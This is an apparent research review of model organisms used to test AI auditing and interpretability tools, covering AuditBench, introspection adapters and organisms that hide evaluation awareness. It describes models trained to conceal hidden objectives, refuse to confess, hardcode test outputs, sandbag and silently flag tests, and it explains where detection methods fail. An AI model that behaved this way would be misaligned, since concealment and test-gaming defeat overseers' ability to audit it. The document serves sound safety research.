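Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, defend tests whose answers researchers could have found more easily by other means. Auditors most need tools that read activations when they have no other way to check the output. For example, Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used interpretability tools to check whether the models recognized tests without saying so, and hedged most of the findings. Karvonen and colleagues propose trying such tools on questions of the same form whose answers can be checked. Success gives some reason to trust a tool, and failure suggests that it will also do poorly on the harder cases. They add that the test is informative only to the extent that the two sets of questions resemble each other.

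Their test uses ordinary models, but the argument also applies to organisms, which have two further advantages. Anyone with the reference model can confirm that the flaw was absent before training. LoRA adapters also take little enough compute to train that a builder can install the same flaw in several ways and see whether a tool's success depends on how the flaw was installed.

Defenders of organisms can also argue that planted flaws should be easier to find than natural ones. A planted flaw tends to be strong and well defined, and the auditor often knows that there is one to find. If a method fails under these conditions, there is no reason to expect it to find a flaw that nobody planted. Critics who think such tests are too easy can accept this, since they question how much passing shows.

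### From a human contest to a benchmark

The precedent is an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing what the objective was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found it, but don't say whether the model was a LoRA organism. The game showed that a blind audit could succeed, but four attempts on one model are too few to rank the tools the teams used. The game is also hard to repeat because it needs willing experts, who can't play again once they know the answer.

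In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 LoRA organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B, all playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. The organisms cover 14 behaviours, with four organisms for each. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 synthetic documents about researchers who observed it in PRISM-4.

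The versions also differ in how they learned not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model try to extract confessions and another rewrite any confessions so that they revealed nothing. Half of the organisms trained only on the rewritten answers. The other half also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). The models trained with KTO confessed less readily. The document-trained organisms still confessed more readily than the others.

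None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* is a weakened response to harm. They include flattery, invented citations, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. One organism withholds information from users who might hurt animals, so if anything it responds more than usual to one kind of harm. *AuditBench* tests whether an auditor can find hidden behaviours, but a good score is not evidence that a tool can detect a suppressed harm signal.

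The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can converse with the organism and set the system prompt, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a judge model marks any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each organism with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could carry out.

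### Which tools helped

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone. The most successful additions needed no access to the model's activations.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion (the organism continues raw text outside the chat format), with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the organism writes the user's next message), with the helper | 53.2% |
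| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the organism's answer), with the helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (adding an "honesty" direction to the activations) | 22.3% |

The success rates behind these averages varied widely with how the organisms were trained. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of organisms trained on documents and given only the milder training against confession. It is not surprising that running text brought out a behaviour these organisms had learned from running text. On organisms trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

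The tools that read or alter activations show the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained organisms with the milder training. They made little difference on the comparable demonstration-trained organisms, and lowered success by three to four percentage points on the KTO versions. A researcher who had tested the tools only on the first group would have concluded that they work.

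Reading activations sometimes helped a lot with individual behaviours. One organism is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the easiest version of this organism, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 audits by conversation alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. The autoencoder picked out features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. But prefilling or text completion with the helper worked 15 times out of 16, so reading activations wasn't necessary even here.

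Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent, by asking a judge model whether their output pointed to the true behaviour. Tools that scored well didn't always help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool it had. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. In other cases, a tool misled the agent. Organisms steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

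The agent could also fail to interpret good evidence. For the organism that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. These features are easier to connect to the cheating if you already know about it. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

An audit's success rate therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. For a weakened harm signal, it would make sense to score a tool's reading directly first, then test whether an agent can use it.

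### Teaching a model to report its own training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use organisms to build an auditing tool as well as to test one. They start with a reference model $M$ and train many LoRA adapters $\Delta_i$, each of which gives it a known behaviour. They then train one more adapter, $A$, which they add to each organism in turn. The behaviour adapters stay frozen while $A$ learns to make every organism describe its own behaviour when asked. The loss is

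$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, $y$ is a correct description of what organism $i$ learned, and $\oplus$ means adding an adapter. Because $A$ is the same for every organism, it can't memorize one answer. It has to draw on whatever differs between them.

This first stage leaves $A$ prone to inventing behaviours. In a second stage, Shenoy and colleagues apply $A$ to organisms it has not seen, have a judge grade the descriptions from 1 to 10, and use DPO to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. They also pair the true description of an organism with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They built 682 organisms across eight categories, including some that play down fire risks and others that make errors only when correcting spelling.

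The *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter as its extra tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best activation-based tool. The adapter also elicited at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 organisms, although it was not trained on any of them and they had all been trained not to confess.

The size of its lead is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which would cut the lead from six points to one. With only 14 behaviours, a small difference is also weak evidence that one tool is better, however many audits the agent runs. If a tool's success rate varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over the 14 has a standard error of 30/√14, or about 8 points. Comparing two tools on the same behaviours removes some of this error, but a lead of a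 few points might still disappear on a different 14 behaviours.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the method on organisms unlike those used to train it. One was a reconstruction of the model from the human auditing game, with 52 biases that serve its hidden objective. Its answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without it, but never the objective. A second test used nine models that answer encrypted requests for harmful help but behave normally in plain text. With the adapter, the models gave a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine did so at least once. The descriptions mentioned the willingness to help with harmful requests but not the cipher.

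These nine are the most relevant to weakened harm signals, because they comply with requests that the reference model would refuse. But the adapter learned from descriptions of behaviour, so that is what it produces. "I help with harmful requests" would be an accurate report whether the harm signal was suppressed or only disconnected.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without the behaviours it was trained on, it often produced descriptions of those behaviours, especially on the reference model. They measured one false-alarm rate while testing two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, and that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers described the model as deliberately underperforming in some way, compared with 15.8%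 of answers from *AuditBench* organisms without that flaw.

If those rates are accurate, a model that underperforms on purpose is about twice as likely to make such a claim as an honest model. If one model in ten underperforms on purpose, a single claim raises the probability that the model making it is one of them from 10% to about 19%. More answers from the same model would help only if its error rate is typical, because an honest model that makes the claim too often will keep making it.

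### An organism that hides its awareness of being tested

*AuditBench* is about finding what is wrong with a model as a whole, while *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) is about finding what a model has recognized in a single prompt. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test, and developers count these remarks to measure evaluation awareness. If the remarks become rarer, the model may be noticing fewer tests or it may have stopped mentioning them. To find out whether reading activations can show which has happened, researchers need to know what the model recognized in each case.

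Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its answer with a section sign (§) when it recognizes a test, and to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. They did this in three stages, each with a rank-64 LoRA adapter that they merged into the model. The first stage used 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way. The second used reasoning from which another model had removed any mention of tests or the sign. The third used DPO to favour the edited reasoning over the original.

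The training removed most of the model's remarks about being tested. Across 16 datasets, the share of reasoning texts that called the prompt a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%, though it was still 20% on one set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The share that said the user might be trying to evaluate the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

There is good evidence that the sign is linked to being tested. When the system prompt stated that the organism was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset. When the prompt announced an evaluation, the rate on one collection of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Without such an announcement, the sign mostly follows the format of the question. It appeared in 72.4% of answers to prompts that the reference model had labeled as test questions, and in 16.5% of answers to the rest. It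 was less common than average on prompts where the reference model had identified the user as possibly evaluating it. The sign is therefore a better label for recognition of exam-like questions than for suspicion about a user's motives.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every tool on the reference model so that none could learn what the sign meant. The tools did best at the last token before the reasoning began. The figures are median AUCs over four datasets:

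| Tool | Best median AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens, 22 ways of scoring its words | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.661 means that the two classes' averages are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Even that may overstate what the probe found, because when Donnelly and colleagues put 12 unrelated directions through the same procedure, the 95th percentile of the directions' scores at that position was 0.692. The figure for the Jacobian lens is probably inflated too, because they chose its scoring method as the best of 22 using the same four datasets. A scoring method that Anthropic had published earlier reached 0.531.

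The medians also hide an artefact in one of the four datasets, a set of reasoning problems whose prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool could score well on this dataset without detecting any awareness of being tested. On another dataset, made of harmful tasks edited to hint at a test, none of the best readings was distinguishable from chance.

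A direction can influence this behaviour without predicting it. One probe was the average difference in activations between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator. Its median AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. Yet when Donnelly and colleagues added that direction to the activations, the sign appeared in 40.8% of answers to the harmful requests, up from 5.0%. The same could be true of a harm direction, so a successful steering experiment doesn't guarantee that a monitor based on that direction will work.

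This organism tests a different ability from the one needed to detect a weakened harm signal. Its builders trained the model to stop mentioning tests but wanted it to keep recognizing them, so a good tool should find a signal of recognition that is missing from the model's output. In an organism with a suppressed harm signal, the signal itself has shrunk, and a good tool should show that it is smaller than in the reference model. This means running the same prompts through both models, rather than sorting prompts within one model as in the first test. A probe that sorts prompts well can still miss a general decline, such as every score falling by half.

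The recognition may still be present in the activations despite the poor scores, because three rounds of training may have changed its direction. New probes fitted to the organism would help settle this, but they might only learn to predict the sign.

### What a pass or a fail shows

Before attributing a failure to a tool, researchers have to check that the organism shows its labelled behaviour, as Kane and colleagues did with *AuditBench*, and that training hasn't badly damaged it. Wang and colleagues found further evidence that damage matters when they ran nine interpretability tools on the 80 car-buying organisms before and after retraining the organisms with DPO. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most, and changes in these and the other quality measures explained an extra 25% of the variation in its improvement. If the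 flaw is present, the organism isn't badly damaged and the agent didn't cause the failure, then the tool has failed at something it should be able to do, and there is little reason to rely on it to find the same kind of flaw in a model whose flaws are unknown.

A pass shows that the tool can find this kind of flaw when someone has installed it in this way. The *AuditBench* success rate can't show more than that, partly because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this. The benchmark would therefore never penalise an agent for always suspecting something. Estimating the false-alarm rate fairly requires models without the flaw, ideally matched controls.

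A method that passes on these organisms may not work on flaws that nobody planted, and a result from Karvonen and colleagues is discouraging. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary chat models. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed two variables. They gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words had all helped in earlier audits of organisms. Here, none of them improved on reading the conversation alone, and this held for agents built on models from three companies. The task also differed from the earlier audits, because the agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it, so the absence of a planted flaw may not explain all of the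 drop.

The known answer is also harder to establish for an organism with a weakened harm signal. *AuditBench* can confirm from a model's replies that it flatters people. A weakened harm signal doesn't show in replies, so the builder needs a direction or a probe to confirm it. If an auditor then finds the flaw with a similar probe, the result may show only that two similar instruments agree. One safeguard is to confirm the weakening with several methods on one set of prompts, then test an auditing tool built by a different method on prompts that neither side has used.

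## The case that narrow fine-tuning makes detection too easy

Training a model organism on a single narrow subject can make a weak detection tool look good. This is the reverse of the problem Wang and colleagues found, where training damage can make a good tool look bad. If all of an organism's training documents are about cakes, its activations may contain information about cakes whatever text it is processing. A tool that picks this up will identify the hidden behaviour easily, but it may fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour from varied data.

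### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built on seven models with one to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes or a report that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Six were emergent misalignment organisms trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six play a game in which they give hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Most of the 33 are LoRA organisms.

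The method, which Minder and colleagues call the Activation Difference Lens, begins with 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the training. They run each sample through the organism and its reference model, take the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens, and average the difference at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{organism}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x_i)\right]$$

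Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ samples and $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$. Changes that depend on the text tend to cancel in the average, so $\bar\delta_j$ mostly contains what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

Minder and colleagues then translate this vector into words with the logit lens and a tool called Patchscope. For Patchscope, they give the organism a short prompt in which several arbitrary words each appear twice, replace the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, and record which words the organism predicts next. For the cat-loving organism, these include "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A grader model given the subject of the training rated between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words as relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the type of organism and the base model.

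They also steer with the vector, adding it at every token while the organism answers 20 everyday prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving organism mentions coffee for cat lovers, and an organism trained on risky financial advice recommends high-growth stocks.

Finally, Minder and colleagues gave the word lists and the steered answers to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the organism had learned. Black-box agents received only the ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both kinds of agent could also send a limited number of their own prompts to the organism and its reference model. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject or aim of the training, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

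| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did not need to be especially capable. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the agent with activation differences reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the black-box agent with 50 prompts. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the agent often failed to use good evidence.

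For organisms trained on harmful advice, an agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the subject, such as medicine, without noticing anything wrong with the advice. When the agent could not send prompts, it reliably recognized misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misalignment organisms. In the other three, the trace showed the subject of the training more clearly than the flaw.

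The exact reference model isn't essential either. Minder and colleagues compared false-fact organisms built on two chat models with the raw models that preceded chat training. The differences now included everything that chat training had changed, but the agent's grades were not significantly lower. Fine-tuning on forty thousand documents about one subject had left a more readable trace than the much broader chat training before it.

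### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents slightly better by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training data penalizes it for doing so on other subjects. If overfitting is the cause, removing the trace should make the organism worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting unrelated text.

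To test this, they ran the organism and its reference model side by side on the same text and swapped one component of the activations. With $u$ as the vector $\bar\delta_j$ scaled to length one, the altered activation is

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{organism}} + \left[\left(h^{\text{reference}} - h^{\text{organism}}\right)\cdot u\right]u$$

The researchers replaced the activation's component along the trace with the reference model's value and left every other direction unchanged. They then measured how much this changed the model organism's prediction error.

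On the training documents, the error clearly rose in all three models Minder and colleagues tested, as predicted. On unrelated text, it fell as predicted for the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B. As a comparison, they repeated the swap along directions taken from pairs of random tokens. These swaps usually had almost no effect, but they also disturbed Gemma, so Minder and colleagues attribute its result to fine-tuning having changed its activations more generally. All of this evidence comes from organisms trained on false facts, so it is less certain that overfitting also explains the traces in the misalignment organisms.

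LoRA does not cause these traces. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three of the false-fact datasets and updated every weight, the traces were slightly stronger than with adapters. In one fully fine-tuned model, they could read relevant words from its activations without subtracting the reference model's.

Broad training leaves much less for this kind of analysis to detect. Minder and colleagues used the same method to compare three ordinary chat models with the base models they were trained from, and found little or nothing that clearly reflected chat training. This evidence is limited because chat training has no single subject that a list of words could reveal, and because they had to use a public dataset in place of the companies' own training data.

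Three models adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images make a better comparison, since each was trained on varied examples within one subject. Their traces were faint, but an agent that had only the activation differences still outperformed a black-box agent with 50 prompts. That agent lost most of this advantage when it could also send five prompts, often because it described imaginary pictures to the models and asked about them. A trace can survive more realistic training, but it is much weaker than in most organisms.

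### Mixing in unrelated data

If the trace arises because the training documents share a subject, adding text on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even one web sample for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2.

Mixing in web text can also weaken the behaviour. Minder and colleagues measured the strength of each organism's false belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of two accounts of the facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text almost entirely removed the trace but also weakened the belief. The Qwen and Gemma models showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief. When mixing makes an organism harder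 to detect, the builder therefore has to check that the behaviour is still as strong.

Organisms trained on harmful advice kept more of their trace. Minder and colleagues retrained the medical, financial and sports organisms with ordinary conversations mixed into the data. The models remained misaligned, and the rate of misalignment depended far more on the subject of the advice than on whether the data was mixed. The traces weakened, but the agent with activation differences still scored higher than the black-box agent with 50 prompts.

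They also tried to block the trace during training by removing the activations' component along the five $\bar\delta_j$ vectors at every step. This helped only modestly, possibly because training can encode the same subject along other directions. The agent's grades fell in just one of three models. They advise builders to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the organism still learns the behaviour.

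### The same behaviour, trained in seven ways

The trade-off between trace and behaviour makes it hard to compare training methods, because an organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in how often organisms show their behaviour. They trained 61 organisms with seven methods on two models of about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. (The paper's conference abstract describes a version with 54 organisms, also trained with seven methods.) None of the organisms uses LoRA.

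The organisms fall into three families. One repeats eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. Another favours Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third mentions submarines when discussing military subjects. Combining the three behaviours with seven methods and two base models gives 42 organisms. The other 19 are variants of the OLMo organisms. Of these, 14 learned the false baking facts from data in a different order, and five learned to mention submarines from newly generated data.

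Six of the methods start from a finished chat model and train it on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the behaviour at an earlier stage of training. OLMo's developers published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could rerun its original preference training on about 378,000 pairs, with less than 2.5% of them altered or added to show the behaviour. The model learns the behaviour alongside everything else in that stage, which is closer to how a flaw in a company's training data might reach a finished model.

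Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each organism showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the methods matched in strength within each family. The OLMo organisms made with integrated DPO stated a false cake fact in 30.6% of responses, favoured Italian food in 11.5% and mentioned submarines in 80.5%. Without this training, the rates were 3.2%, 3.0% and 20.7%. Nearly all the other organisms came within six percentage points of the integrated DPO version, and the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts.

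They also checked whether an investigator model could guess the behaviour from an organism's ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It often guessed correctly for the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so they left the document-trained submarine organisms out of the main comparison.

Large differences remained. The table shows how much probability the logit lens assigned to relevant words when Szablewski and colleagues applied it to activation differences in the OLMo submarine organisms.

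| Training method | How often the organism mentions submarines | Relevant words, last layer | Relevant words, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Preference pairs | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

At the last layer, the organism trained on plain demonstrations was 20 times as readable as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, it was the least readable of the five. Someone who tested the lens on only one organism at one layer could have reached very different conclusions about the lens, depending on which organism and layer they chose.

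Results from activation oracles and steering varied just as widely. Szablewski and colleagues gave an investigator model either the oracle's descriptions of activation differences on unrelated prompts or the organism's steered and unsteered answers, and asked it to name the behaviour. The integrated organism scored lowest or close to lowest with both tools in every family and on both base models. The other methods had no consistent order. A method that made the Italian-food organism's behaviour easy to identify might not do the same for the cake organism, and some rankings changed between OLMo and Gemma.

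The Jacobian lens broadly agreed with the logit lens, but this adds little independent support because the two are identical at the last layer. Sparse autoencoders did worst. On unrelated prompts, they found a signal above the noise level in only one of the 12 Gemma organisms tested.

Chance differences between training runs explain little of this. Changing the order of the training data barely affected the scores, although Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake organisms, which were hard to read anyway. Changing the data had a larger effect. The submarine organisms trained on newly generated preference pairs and demonstrations were generally harder to read than those trained on text adapted from existing datasets.

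### Why mixing gave different results

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo organisms, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the sharp drop that Minder and colleagues saw after mixing in far less of it.

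The two teams measured slightly different things. Minder and colleagues added web text to a fixed set of documents and allowed the behaviour to weaken. Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour constant, which sometimes required more training on it. Their mixed OLMo cake organism trained with preference pairs was trained on about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The additional training could have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

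The document-trained organisms also differ greatly in scale. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents, whereas Szablewski and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 training samples, including the unrelated data. Training on fewer documents also reduces the trace, so mixing may have had less of it left to remove. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the teams also used different tools.

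### What defenders of organisms can reply

Even if organisms are easy targets, they are still useful for ruling out tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed almost nothing in the organisms of Szablewski and colleagues, and the cake facts were hard to find with most tools even when the researchers could subtract the reference model.

Builders can also make organisms that are harder to detect. Rerunning a whole stage of training is expensive and requires data that few companies publish, but Szablewski and colleagues found a cheaper method. They had each organism answer prompts and then trained an unaltered model on the answers, producing 96 "students". Each student had a different base model from its teacher, which avoids the subliminal transfer that can occur between models with the same origin. They again matched the strength of the behaviour.

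Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms. They identified it 6.0% of the time in students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs after chat training, compared with 10.8% for integrated organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers express the behaviour in a model's normal style, so the student doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

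Model organisms that are harder to detect are not necessarily more realistic. The students still learned from a small dataset, often about one subject, and their low scores don't show that their activations resemble those of a model whose flaw arose by accident. Integrated training is arguably more realistic because it copies a real training stage, but it covers only that stage, in small models with harmless behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned even earlier to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

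Reliance on a reference model is another reason for caution about whether these results transfer. For the submarine organism trained on demonstrations, the logit lens gave relevant words 68.7% of the probability when applied to the difference between the organism's activations and the reference model's, but only about 0.001% when applied to the organism's activations alone. Researchers usually have the reference model for a LoRA organism, but an auditor of a commercial model may have no comparable version without the flaw.

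The best response to this variation is to test a tool on several versions of the same behaviour and report the range of results. *AuditBench* includes organisms trained in different ways but does not equalize the strength of the behaviour. Some of the large differences between its document-trained and demonstration-trained organisms could therefore reflect how strongly the models show their behaviours.

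### Whether the objection applies to a weakened signal

Both studies planted something new for a tool to find, such as a false fact, a preference or a habit of giving bad advice. Neither included an organism with a suppressed harm signal, which is something the model has lost, so whether the objection applies to such an organism can only be inferred.

Suppose harmless prompts average 2 along the harm direction, and training lowers the average for harmful prompts from 6 to 3.5 without changing the harmless ones. If one in a hundred samples of ordinary web text is harmful, the average over that text changes by only 0.01 × (3.5 − 6) = −0.025, compared with −2.5 on harmful prompts. An auditor who averaged differences over unrelated text would probably miss the suppression. If training instead halved every score, harmless text would drop from 2 to 1, and the average would drop noticeably. Even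 then, it isn't clear which words a lens would produce for a weakened signal.

The training data could still make the organism easy to detect. If its builder trained it on compliant answers to dangerous requests, the training examples would share a subject, and the model's activations might reveal that subject on any text. An auditor could then correctly guess, without measuring the harm signal, that the model's response to harm had changed. A disconnected organism trained on the same data might show much the same trace, although its harm signal would be intact. The objection therefore applies in full to tools that look for whatever fine-tuning changed.

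This objection applies less to a tool that compares harmful with harmless prompts. If training adds the same vector to every activation, every score along the harm direction shifts by the same amount. That leaves the separation and the AUC unchanged, though it can push scores across a monitor's fixed threshold. In practice, Minder and colleagues found that the trace left by fine-tuning varies with position and is generally less informative further into a text. Researchers usually read the harm signal at the end of a prompt, where the trace may be weaker but could still depend on what the prompt is about.

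Szablewski and colleagues found that organisms that behave alike can differ greatly inside. Two training methods that produce the same rate of harmful compliance might therefore weaken the harm signal by different amounts, or one might weaken it while the other rotates it. A probe that detects the flaw after one kind of training might miss it after another.

An experiment could test both concerns. A builder would train organisms to have a weakened harm signal using demonstrations, preference pairs, mixed data and distillation from another organism. They would adjust the training until the separation had fallen by the same amount in each, say from 4 to 2, and confirm this with newly fitted probes on held-out prompts. Every organism would need a matched control. The builder would then apply each auditing tool to unrelated text and to pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

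If a tool succeeded much less often after mixed training than after narrow training, while the suppression stayed the same, it was probably relying on the trace. Flagging the controls as often as the organisms would also suggest this. A tool that detected the weakening after every kind of training without flagging the controls would have passed a much stronger test than any single organism can provide.

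## The case that fine-tuning changes refusal and leaves harm recognition in place

A model organism can test whether a tool detects a weakened harm signal only if the signal is actually weaker. Many models that answer dangerous requests after fine-tuning may not meet this condition. On one view, they still recognise harm but have stopped acting on it, so it is a mistake to call them harm-blind. For example, the code-writing models that Tian et al. fine-tuned complied with nearly every harmful request, yet newly trained probes could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

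Fine-tuning on compliant answers would be expected to change refusal and leave harm recognition in place, because the loss rewards a model for writing those answers, not for confusing harmful requests with harmless ones. To explain how a poison works, the model still has to represent that the question is about poison. Breaking the link between that information and refusal may take a smaller change than erasing the information.

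### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, whose prompts have a few formatting tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. When the researchers left out those tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Because the requests had not changed, the researchers suspected that the models have encoded harmfulness by the last token of the request and encode refusal in the formatting tokens after it.

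To test this, they computed two averages at each layer: $\mu_R$, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refuses, and $\mu_A$, the average for harmless requests that it accepts. They scored any other activation $h$ by which average it resembles more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

Activations grouped by harm at the last token of the request, where harmful requests that the model accepted mostly had positive scores and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative scores. At the last token of the whole input, the pattern reversed and the activations grouped by refusal. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

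Grouping shows only what the activations correlate with, so Zhao and colleagues also tested what the two directions do. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to answer with a word of agreement to report harm. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harm direction from harmful requests led the models to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

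The harm direction result is more convincing than the refusal direction result, because its answers moved the opposite way from a refusal. The refusal direction may just favour words such as "No", which would hide any effect it had on the model's judgement. The comparison is also uneven, because Zhao and colleagues applied the refusal direction to all input tokens, since it did almost nothing when applied to the request alone. They also worded the question differently for different models.

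In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a similar test on newer chat models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But a rerun on Llama compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. In that rerun, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence is better for Qwen models than for Llama models.

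There may also be more than one harm direction. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. When they subtracted the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests in that category, the model answered "No" to all of them. It answered "No" to 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, and to 52% when they subtracted the average of all the categories' directions. A builder who measures only an average harm direction could miss a loss confined to one kind of harm.

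### How the angle changes with depth

The harm and refusal signals are easier to tell apart in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each signal throughout Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, until they were almost perpendicular at layer 27. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

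This affects how researchers should measure an organism. If training moves an activation a distance $d$ along the refusal direction and changes nothing else, the harm score changes by

$$d \times \cos\theta$$

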